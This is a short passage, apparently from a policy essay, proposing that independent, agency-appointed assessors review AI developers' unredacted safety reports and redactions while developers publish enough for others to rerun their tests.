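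Legislators could change this without making the secrets public. They could require assessors to send their unredacted reports to an agency that can demand corrections or delay a release. The agency would also appoint the assessors, so that the developer could not remove them. The developer would still publish enough for others to rerun its tests. The assessors would handle the tests that outsiders cannot rerun, such as those on the behaviour of unreleased models, and would check whether each redaction hides something the public needs to know.
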